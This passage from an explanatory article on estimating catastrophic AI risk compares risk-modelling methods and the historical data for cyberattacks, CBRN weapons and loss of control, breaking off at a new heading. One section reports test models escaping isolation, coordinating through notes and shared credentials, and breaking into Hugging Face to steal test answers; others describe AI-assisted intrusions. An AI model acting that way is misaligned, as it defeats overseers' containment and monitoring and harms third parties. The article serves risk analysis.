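# Estimating catastrophic harm from AI: methods compared across cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control

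## What a risk model is and what it has to estimate

Catastrophic-risk modelling for artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how likely AI systems are to contribute to harm on a mass scale, how large that harm would be, and what chain of events would cause it. Researchers apply it mainly to three kinds of risk. People might use AI to carry out cyberattacks, or to prepare attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can readily stop or correct them. The field is young, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on developers to do this kind of modelling. The field borrows most of its tools from nuclear engineering, where analysts in the 1970s also had to quantify the risk of disasters that had not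 happened yet.

A risk model explicitly describes how a source of danger leads to harm, with or without numbers attached to the steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which lays out the steps from danger to damage, and risk estimation, which puts a likelihood and a size on them. It argues that modelers need scenarios to avoid missing whole routes to harm, and numbers to decide which route deserves attention first. The numbers can be approximate, as in the British government's National Risk Register, which sorts threats from pandemics to cyberattacks into broad bands of likelihood and impact.

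### Hazard, capability, risk and harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as deaths, injuries or lost money. Risk also includes the chance that the hazard causes that harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) illustrated the difference between hazard and risk in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* with the example of crossing an ocean. The same ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is much greater in a rowboat than on a liner. They expressed risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

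A dangerous capability of an AI model, such as skill at finding flaws in software, is a hazard in this sense. Developers measure such capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. Touzet and colleagues treat this score as an input to a risk model rather than as a measure of risk. A score gives no information about how many people want to cause the harm, which targets they would choose, or how well those targets defend themselves. It may also fail to isolate the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, since success can depend on several abilities.

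An AI model's score on a capability test can be a poor guide to how much the model raises risk. Suppose an attack requires five steps in a row and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each, so the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that guaranteed success at one step would get a perfect score on a test of that step but would only double the attacker's overall chance, to about 6%. A model that raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 60% would have unremarkable results on each test but would raise the attacker's overall chance to nearly 8%.

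If careful testing shows that a model cannot help with any step of an attack, it adds almost no risk by that route, whatever the other quantities are. But if the model scores high, modellers still have to estimate all the other quantities. They call each quantity a risk factor, and anything measurable that they use to estimate one, such as a benchmark score, a key risk indicator.

### Three questions and one equation

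Kaplan and Garrick built their definition of risk on three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? An answer to "what can happen" is a scenario, meaning one defined sequence of events from hazard to harm, with a stated actor, target and method where there is an attacker. If scenario sᵢ has probability pᵢ and causes damage xᵢ, the risk is the whole set of such triplets:

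R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A risk curve shows, for each level of damage, the chance of reaching or exceeding that level. Analysts build it by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst.

The working formula in most models of attacks is simpler:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

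If attackers make 20 attempts a year, succeed in 5% of them and do $2 million of damage each time, the expected harm is $2 million a year. If there are several scenarios, the modeller adds up the expected harm from each. Most models split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and split the chance of success into the chances of completing each successive step.

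Kaplan and Garrick disliked defining risk as this kind of product. A yearly 1-in-10 chance of 10 deaths and a yearly 1-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death a year, but few governments would treat them alike. Multiplying hides the extreme outcomes that make a risk catastrophic. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, objects to it because some decision-makers give extra weight to those extremes. The equation is still a good way to combine estimates, as long as the modeller reports the spread of possible outcomes alongside the average.

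To account for scenarios that nobody has thought of, Kaplan and Garrick added an "other" category to the list and asked what probability to assign it. They pointed out that some evidence always exists, because an "other" event has not happened yet, or it would already be on the list. That evidence carries some weight for a technology that has operated for decades, but very little for an AI model released last month.

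### Tools for building and calculating

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backward to its causes. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and joins the causes below it with AND gates, where the event needs all of them, and OR gates, where any one is enough. For example, for a hospital to lose its records to ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays), an intruder must get in AND the backups must fail. The intruder can get in with a stolen password OR through an unpatched server. Suppose the yearly chances are 10% for the password, 5% for the server and 20% for backup failure, all independent. The chance of a break-in is then 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%, and the chance of losing the records is 0.145 × 0.20, or 2.9%. The tree is useful even without the figures, because it shows that better backups would help protect the records whichever way the intruder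 got in.

An event tree runs forward from a first event and branches wherever something can hold or fail. Touzet and colleagues sketch one that begins when a developer releases, without enough safeguards, a model that can create very convincing phishing schemes (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or access). The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences miss the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. With invented probabilities of 90%, 10% and 1%, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened, the worst branch has a chance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,100. Analysts often combine the two kinds of tree, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree for the chance that each barrier in it fails.

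A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and their dependencies, with a table of probabilities for each variable given those that feed into it. Evidence about one variable updates the probabilities of the others. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can give attackers real help. A model with that ability would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and one without it would pass 40% of the time, perhaps because the questions had leaked into its training data. A pass therefore raises the 30% to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.28), or 49%. If attacks succeed 20% of the time with real help and 5% without, the estimated chance of success rises from 9.5% to 12.4%, so the pass is modest evidence of danger in this network. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, value these networks for making dependencies explicit, but warn that large ones are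 hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for all the tables.

Monte Carlo simulation deals with inputs that nobody knows exactly. The modeller gives each input a range of values with probabilities attached, and a computer draws a value for each at random, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the central estimates are 100 attempts a year, a 1% success rate and $1 million of harm per success. Multiplying them gives $1 million a year. Suppose also that each input follows a lognormal distribution, with a 90% range from a tenth of the central estimate to ten times it. The simulation then gives a 90% range from about $19,000 to $54 million a year. The average is near $19 million, nineteen times the product of the central estimates, because the rare draws in which all three inputs are high account for most of the total.

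That calculation treats the inputs as independent, and they often are not. If an attack is profitable, more people try it, so attempts and harm rise together, which raises the upper end of the range. Repeated attempts are not independent either. Touzet and colleagues note that a phisher who has failed a hundred times designs the next message with those failures in mind. A model that treats attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success, will understate the chance of an eventual breach.

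### Uncertainty, variation and the baseline

A forecast of harm is uncertain for two reasons, which Paté-Cornell illustrates with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a one in six chance, but the next throw is still unpredictable. Statisticians call this natural variation aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, the chances themselves are also in doubt, which is epistemic uncertainty. In the example of 20 attacks a year with a 5% success rate, natural variation would leave about 36% of years with no successful attack, even if the 5% were exactly right. More evidence reduces uncertainty about whether the true rate is 1% or 20%, but not the natural variation.

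In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recommended giving a range of possible frequencies and stating how much confidence each deserves, a format he called "probability of frequency". For AI, by far the largest part of the uncertainty is about what the frequencies are. A year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a single figure such as "2% a year" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

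For misuse by people, a model also needs two versions of every estimate, one without AI and one with it. The baseline risk is the risk if attackers had no help from AI, and uplift is the change that access to AI brings, either in one risk factor or in the whole risk. In the earlier example, the baseline was 20 × 5% × $2 million, or $2 million a year. If AI raised the number of attempts to 30 and the success rate to 8%, the total would be $4.8 million a year and the uplift $2.8 million. The success rate would rise by 60% but the total risk by 140%, so an uplift figure is hard to interpret unless its author states which quantity it refers to.

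A baseline usually starts from a base rate, which is how often that kind of event has happened in the past. There are few records of the worst events. Records of common events are becoming less suitable, because once most attackers use AI, a count of recent attacks no longer shows how often attacks would happen without it.

### Three domains

Of the three areas, cyberattacks provide the most data, because they happen constantly and involve many attackers and targets. Companies also had numerical models of cyber risk before AI was involved. According to Jackson and colleagues, the most mature is Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which breaks the risk into the frequency of threats, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss, nearly the same terms as in the equation above. But its designers had in mind human attackers with fairly stable habits. The plentiful data also concern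 ordinary theft and disruption, while a catastrophic-risk model has to estimate the risk from much larger attacks.

Attempts at mass killing with CBRN weapons are rare, so any estimate of their frequency rests on few cases. A single successful attack could cause anything from a handful of casualties to, with a contagious disease, deaths across the world. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ in what an attacker needs and in how the damage spreads, so one model cannot cover all four. A lack of expertise has kept most would-be attackers from succeeding, so the central question about AI is usually how much of that expertise it could supply.

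Loss of control fits the equation least well. In a world without AI there is no AI system to lose control of, so the baseline is zero by definition and the uplift is the whole risk. Comparing groups with and without AI is a natural way to study misuse, but it makes no sense here. The scenario also doesn't need a human attacker. Someone could set a system loose on purpose, but people could also lose control of one by accident, and then it is unclear what would count as an "attempt", such as a training run, a deployment or a single task. Touzet and colleagues show how an analyst might start without settling this, using a bow-tie diagram. It places a fault tree of causes and an event tree of consequences on either side of one critical event, here the moment when a human loses effective control of a powerful AI agent. The causes include a system that only appears to share its developers' goals,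 with barriers such as tools for inspecting its internal workings. The consequences include the system acquiring new resources, with barriers such as an internationally coordinated shutdown. The diagram organizes the problem clearly, but almost none of its branches has an observed frequency.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers had faced a similar problem. A 1957 report known as WASH-740 estimated that the worst reactor accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, but treated its probability as unknowable. An attempt in the mid-1960s to add a probability produced implausibly low figures. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history from the US nuclear regulator, a contractor's estimates went as low as 1 in 10¹⁶ per year, or one major accident per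 reactor in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw the industry, did not publish the work. When Senator Mike Gravel asked for it in 1970, the commission refused and committed to a new study.

Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed that study, which took 60 people three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over regulation of the industry, published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team used event trees to define thousands of paths from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, to a release of radioactivity. It used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail, based on records of pumps, valves and human mistakes. It then modelled 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. The team estimated that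 a reactor core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year, and that most such accidents would kill nobody. The worst case was 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion. For 100 reactors together, the team put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, which it noted was also the chance of a meteor killing that many in an American population centre.

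The team left sabotage out of these figures because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability of a deliberate attack on any target. A model of AI misuse has to include an estimate of that probability.

The comparisons with meteors and other dangers drew much of the criticism. They could make the work seem more precise than it was, and Representative Morris Udall pressed the NRC for an outside review. The review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, called fault trees and event trees the best available tool where the data were adequate. But it found that the team had greatly understated its margins of error. Some of the data were too thin, and the team had no sound way to quantify common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a fire, disables several safety systems together. The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They criticized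 the executive summary most harshly because they thought it described the report poorly.

The NRC accepted the criticism on 18 January 1979, in a statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. In the same statement, it still supported wider use of this kind of analysis, which engineers call probabilistic risk assessment. The accompanying instructions let staff use the study's figures to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any decision.

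Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape slowly, while unclear instruments misled the operators. Regulators had long concentrated on large, sudden pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks mattered more. Bartel notes that the team had foreseen this type of accident and had expected the containment building to hold in most cases, as it did. But the team had not foreseen the actual sequence, in which operators shut off pumps they needed, and it had studied a different reactor design. The study was better at identifying the sources of danger than at estimating the probability of a meltdown. At its figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a core melt about once in 200 years, but this partial melt came within four years of publication.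 One event cannot establish a rate, but this one does not support the study's figure, which the NRC had just disowned.

Analysts later extended the method to fires, earthquakes and human error. When the NRC repeated the analysis for five plants in 1990, it reported kinds of failure that the 1975 team had not fully recognised, such as leaking seals on coolant pumps. It advised caution about any estimated frequency of core damage below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, even though it had 15 more years of data on reactors that had changed little.

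### Why the method fits AI less well

Rasmussen's team had a physical reason to believe that its list of accidents was nearly complete. A large release of radioactivity could happen only if the fuel melted, and engineers could trace the ways that might happen. With general-purpose AI, there is no single event that must precede every serious harm. The same model writes software, answers questions about biology and runs tasks on other people's computers, and its users keep finding new uses for it. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, see this as the main obstacle, because classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify the failure modes in advance, and they cannot do so for these systems.

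Fault trees are also hard to apply to AI because a model has no components with known functions and failure rates. A reactor's fault tree ends in parts such as pumps and valves, whose failure rates have been recorded at other plants. Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its output improves, and they have no blueprint that explains what the settings do. Its failures can be hard to notice, since a wrong answer may look just like a right one. Touzet and colleagues add that behaviour in the laboratory gives no certainty about behaviour elsewhere, which makes test data a weaker substitute for a record of failures.

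Some researchers have responded by relying less on precise risk estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe one adaptation that examines an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions available to it and the areas of life it could affect. It then reports bands of risk instead of single probabilities, with the assumptions written out. The NRC's 1979 instructions suggest using a model to compare options rather than to estimate total risk. A model whose total could be wrong by a factor of a hundred may still show that one safeguard blocks more routes to harm than another. That comparison holds only if the scenarios missing from the model would not reverse the ranking, and nobody can yet say how many are missing for general-purpose AI.

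## What the historical record offers in each domain

Calculating a base rate requires counting the events and the years or attempts in which they could have happened. Records of cyberattacks contain many events but miss most of the attempts. For CBRN weapons, the years are easy to count, but there are few events. For loss of control, companies have so far reported only small incidents and near misses.

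### Cyberattacks: many incidents, patchy records

An incident enters a database only after someone has detected, reported and recorded it. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) explains why some are missing. Victims often don't notice a data theft, because its effects are not immediately tangible. A company that does notice has a reason to keep quiet, since the news may put off customers and investors. After US states began requiring companies to disclose data breaches, the number of recorded breaches grew substantially, so a rising count may reflect a new law as well as more crime.

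Mandatory reporting leaves gaps too. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, used freedom-of-information requests to collect the reports that British operators of essential services had to file in 2024. They found 30 cybersecurity incidents, and none of any kind in the energy sector. Over a partly overlapping year, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre counted 89 incidents that it rated significant or highly significant. The two counts are based on different definitions, so the gap between them does not show how many operators broke the reporting rules, but neither is an obvious starting point for a model. News coverage misses far more. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3% of incidents become public, with the chance depending on the victim's revenue, its industry and the type of incident. The incidents that become public are therefore not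 typical, and multiplying their number by 33 would give a poor estimate of the total.

Failed attacks are even harder to count, but modellers need those counts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models cyberattacks using four risk factors, including the chance that an attack succeeds. A record that leaves out most failures makes that chance look too high. For example, if attackers make 100 attempts and succeed in 10, but the record includes only the successes and 10 of the failures, the success rate appears to be 50% instead of 10%.

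Even the commonest type of attack has no agreed frequency. Ali and Hicks collected several figures for ransomware:

| Record | What it covers | Share that was ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre, 2025 review | Incidents rated significant or highly significant | 10% |
| EU Agency for Cybersecurity, July 2023 to June 2024 | About 11,000 incidents, from public sources and the agency's own intelligence | 26% |
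| Waterfall Security, 2024 | Public incidents with physical effects on industrial systems | 87% |
| Mandatory health-sector reports, England, 2024 | Five cyberattacks | 100% |

Each figure may be right for the incidents it covers. A modeller estimating the number of ransomware attacks a year has to decide which of these sets of incidents the scenario belongs to, and that choice can change the estimate tenfold.

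Data are especially scarce for industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power grids and water plants, where an attack could do serious physical damage. Lemiesa, Pal and Siegel (2025), in *AI on Small and Noisy Data Is Ineffective*, built a small Bayesian network for detecting intruders in such a system and added errors to its probability tables. Even small errors made detection much less accurate. Many operators have no incident history from which to fill in those tables.

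Databases of AI incidents are also biased because they depend on the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclosed to investors, warns that such databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. They can also count one event twice. The AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses AI-generated summaries, has one entry for an attack on Mexican government agencies, OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), and another for a water utility hit in the same campaign, OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how often AI causes harm.

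### Why average losses mislead

The size of losses is harder to estimate than their number. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) analyzed a leading commercial dataset of 132,126 cyber incidents from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 of them, fewer than 3%, had both a recorded loss and full details of the company. Among these, a few enormous losses raised the mean far above the median. The paper found that losses had grown over the period, whereas two earlier studies had found them shrinking.

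A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate the total. Suppose cyberattacks cost a country $10 million in an ordinary year but $10 billion in one year out of 100, on average. The true average is then about $110 million a year, but no 20-year record would give an average close to that. Such a record has an 82% chance of containing no $10 billion year, in which case its average is $10 million, about one-eleventh of the true figure. With one such year, its average is about $510 million, nearly five times the true figure.

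For the largest losses, Malavasi and colleagues use a standard model in which the chance of a loss greater than x falls roughly as a power of x:

P(loss > x) ≈ C · x^(−τ)

The exponent τ (tau) sets how quickly large losses become rare. If τ is 2, losses ten times as large are a hundred times rarer, and the average stabilises as data accumulate. If τ is 1, losses ten times as large are only ten times rarer. Incidents costing $10 million to $100 million then add as much to the total as those costing $1 million to $10 million, and each further tenfold band adds the same again. When τ is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average. Real losses can't exceed the value of everything there is to lose, so a modeller can cap them, but the average then depends mostly on where the modeller sets the cap.

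Recorded cyber losses seem to be heavy-tailed enough that a few extreme losses can make averages unreliable. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022), which uses data from the same provider, reports that losses in every group were too heavy-tailed for an estimation method that relies on averages. The figures are also rough because companies round them, report them before all claims are settled, and mix direct costs with indirect ones such as lost income.

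Extending the curve beyond any loss on record means assuming that an attack that shuts down a national power grid is a bigger version of an ordinary data theft. Such an attack may need attackers with different skills and motives. If so, the data on thefts are little help in estimating how often it would happen.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks

The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile mainly from news reports, lists more than 180,000 terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2017. A little over 300 were chemical, about 35 were biological, about a dozen were radiological and none were nuclear. The database includes attempts that failed once they were under way but leaves out plots that stopped earlier and acts by states.

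Most of the chemical attacks hurt few people. The best-known exception is the 1995 release of nerve gas in the Tokyo subway by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, which killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. The group had trained chemists, plenty of money and a production plant, but its nerve gas was impure and its method of spreading it was crude. It had the textbook knowledge but lacked skill in production and delivery. States with whole industries behind them have done much more harm. Iraq's chemical weapons killed thousands of people in the 1980s.

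Biological attacks have killed very few people. In 1984 members of a commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food and made about 750 people ill, none fatally. In 2001 letters containing bacterial spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI attributed them to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. Aum Shinrikyo also tried biological weapons several times, without causing any known deaths. The main obstacle appears to have been practical laboratory skill. The 2001 suspect, the only one with professional training, had that skill. AI has not obviously removed this obstacle. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, which found that turning AI-generated knowledge into a working weapon would still take specialised expertise and physical laboratory work.

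None of these attacks started an epidemic, the outcome that matters most in models of catastrophic biological risk. State programmes are a larger unknown, because a record of attacks omits them unless somebody uses the weapons. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Most of the radiological entries come from one person, who posted a mildly radioactive powder to a series of Japanese government offices in 2000. Counting them as separate attacks would exaggerate how many people have tried. In 1995 Chechen separatists left a radioactive source in a Moscow park and told journalists where to find it, but did not disperse it. The obstacle is material more than knowledge, because a source strong enough to do much damage is hard to obtain and dangerous to handle. The likely damage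 also differs, and is more a matter of contamination and clean-up costs than of mass death.

For nuclear weapons, material is an even greater obstacle. Only the United States has used them in war, in 1945, and no group outside government is known to have built one. States guard enriched uranium and plutonium, and making either takes a large industrial plant. If an attacker cannot get the material, better advice on every other step will not make an attack possible. The same advice could matter a great deal for biological weapons, where skill is the bottleneck, but only to the extent that an AI model can teach that skill.

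### What quiet years can rule out

An absence of events still sets a limit on how frequent they can be. Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance p of happening every year, and the years are independent. The chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Analysts usually set the upper bound at the value of p for which such a quiet run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

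The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Fifty years without a deliberately caused epidemic that killed huge numbers of people rule out only yearly rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1.5% would take about 200 years without one, and typical expert estimates are at or below that rate.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the rate. Fifty years without an attack fit a yearly chance of one in a million better than a chance of 5%, and the calculation gives no reason to think that the true rate is near the limit. The bound also cannot show a change in risk quickly. If AI raised the yearly chance of an attack from 0.3% to 1.5%, a fivefold increase, the chance of a decade without one would fall only from 97% to 86%.

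The formula also assumes that the risk was the same in all n years. Biology has changed a lot in 50 years, so the older half of the record may reflect a different risk. AI models change even faster. For a capability that has existed for one year, n is 1 and the exact bound is 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

### What companies have seen of AI misuse

Since there are so few past catastrophes to count, modellers also look at how people already use AI to cause lesser harm, which AI developers can see directly on their own systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's Claude models, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports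 that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted this method. AI agents carried out much of the intrusion, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. This is evidence about the number of capable attackers, because one person could now do work that used to need a team.

Some cases include figures that modellers rarely get. A single French-speaking activist had a list of 42 target organisations and broke into at least 14, a success rate of at least one in three. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating a method that had worked once. This can inform estimates of the number of attempts per attacker. The same group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. In another case, criminals broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200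 of its customers, which can inform estimates of the harm per success.

Anthropic chose these cases for being notable and says that they are not typical, so a success rate of one in three is probably much too high for attackers in general. Its broader conclusions may be more useful to a modeller. Anthropic judged that none of the attacks depended on a wholly new technique, and that people directed every step in several of the most serious ones. It also judged that AI made attacks cheaper, which made more targets worth attacking, but left the possible payoff largely unchanged. If this is right, AI has so far raised the number of attempts more than the harm each one does.

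Anthropic has also analysed a larger group, the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the findings, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to write malicious software. This shows which steps attackers want help with, but not what share of all attackers use AI, because the sample contains only people Anthropic caught.

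According to the security company Check Point, a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, using commercial AI models to do the exploitation work. Researchers at another firm, Gambit Security, discovered this only because they happened to recover files from the attacker's own servers, so the attack is better documented than most. The extent of the harm is still disputed. The OECD's summary lists 150 gigabytes of stolen taxpayer and voter data, and Lee gives a figure of some 400 million records. But ThePrint reported that Mexico's tax authority had found no evidence of a breach in its access logs, and that the national electoral institute had not identified one either. Anthropic confirmed that it had investigated and banned the accounts involved.

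The recovered files also include a record of a failure, which is rare in attack records. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security firm Dragos, uses more than 350 of the files to describe the intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey. The attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial equipment. While exploring the office network, Claude identified a server connected to the utility's industrial systems as a valuable target. It then tried a large number of passwords, but none worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further. The AI models used well-known techniques and contributed nothing new against industrial systems, but they cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours. For a risk model, the case suggests higher values for the number of attempts and for the chance that an attacker finds a critical target, but it gives no reason to raise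 the chance of physical damage.

On biology, Anthropic's 2026 report describes five cases of scientists who got around the company's regional restrictions and used Claude for research that could serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, its filters confined a researcher to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. In another, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had a newer model draft a complete grant application in about an hour. A search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One operator returned within days of a ban. These cases are useful for estimating how many skilled people have both the means to do dangerous research and an interest in AI help, and how well access controls work, but they provide no count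 of attempted attacks.

### Loss of control: one serious incident and its warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and had put the models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI (2026) said in its statement of 21 July that the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's later technical report.

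That report also records a series of near misses. On 8 May an agent given an impossible task tried and failed to break through its restrictions to reach the internet. Within days other agents were leaving each other notes in a shared software store. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a later test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders shut down the software store after finding that agents had taken it over. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents began their next escape the following day. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity from the July break-in until 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

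The models acted against their developer's intentions, but nothing suggests that OpenAI could not have stopped them once it understood what was happening. That makes this a small case of loss of control, or a near miss for a large one. Its main value for a risk model is as evidence of how well barriers work. Isolation failed more than once, and an alarm worked but did not lead anyone to stop the test. Hugging Face's defences caught the intrusion before OpenAI did. No other public case offers as much material for the branches of an event tree. The case is weaker evidence about AI products in ordinary use, because the models were running without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products, on a test that asked them to hack.

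It also shows why analysts cannot make up for the short historical record by counting test runs instead. A million runs without an escape put the chance below 3 in a million per run only if the runs are independent. These runs were not, because the agents passed stolen credentials and methods to one another, so once one had found a way out, the others were more likely to escape.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face described an attack by autonomous AI agents and said it did not know which model was behind them. For five days, the public record showed the case as a cyberattack by an unknown attacker. It might have stayed in that category if OpenAI had not traced the activity to its own test.

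### The disappearing baseline

Recent counts of attacks already include the effect of AI, and few records show which attackers used it, so an analyst cannot simply subtract that effect to recover the no-AI baseline. Suppose attackers would achieve 100 successful attacks a year without AI, that AI raises a user's successes by half, and that 60% of attackers, evenly spread across skill levels, have adopted it. The record would then show 130 successful attacks, rising to 150 if everyone adopted AI the next year. An analyst who took 130 as the no-AI baseline would estimate the uplift at 15% instead of 50%. Another analyst, who knew the 50% from an experiment and applied it to the 130, would predict 195 attacks, 30% too many.

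Comparing attackers who use AI with those who do not would avoid this error only if the two groups were otherwise alike, but early adopters may well be more skilled or determined. Using data from before 2023 creates another problem, because software, defences and criminal business models have changed since then.

Defenders have adopted AI too. Hugging Face used it to detect the July intrusion, and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. The historical record therefore can't supply a baseline that removes AI only from the attackers, because defenders never had today's tools while attackers had those of 2022. That baseline can still be the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to release a model. For CBRN weapons, the record still largely provides a baseline without AI, since almost every recorded attack came before AI models could have helped.

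## Experiments that measure what AI adds

Experiments can supply a baseline for performance without AI, which recent attack records no longer contain. In a randomized uplift trial, researchers give AI to some people, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do the same work. A trial takes months, so researchers more often test a model on its own by asking it questions, setting it practical tasks or instructing it to break into a simulated computer network. Those tests are quicker to repeat, but a risk modeller who relies on them has to guess how much of the AI's ability an attacker could use.

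### Questions and tasks

A question benchmark measures whether a model can answer correctly. The non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong and how to fix them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%. In a separate study, novices with help from AI models scored 28%, which was higher than the experts' average but only about half what the models scored alone.

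A modeller can use such a score to estimate the chance that an attacker gets correct advice, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the attacker can act on that advice. The experts who averaged 22% are working virologists, so outscoring them on this test does not make a novice a better virologist.

A task benchmark tests a model on a piece of work instead of a question. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The records in each task stop where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. An AI agent (a model that can use software tools and work through many steps) reads them and chooses one. Its score is the share of 20 to 22 criteria on which its choice matches the laboratory's. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met just over 40% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments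 well but rarely chose the right next one, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge but had not applied it. A user with enough training to supply such hints might therefore gain more from these agents than a beginner would. One weakness of the scoring is that a sensible experiment can lose marks if the laboratory chose a different one.

Older biology benchmarks may also use unrealistically clean data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI was concerned that charts and images selected for scientific papers leave out the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work.

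In cybersecurity, a typical task is to find or exploit a flaw in software. Some risk models of cyberattacks use scores on the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench to help estimate the chance that an attacker completes one technical step. A flaw planted by a test designer may be easier to find than a real one, so the security company Irregular also tests AI models on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model improved substantially on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the hardest group.

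### Simulated networks

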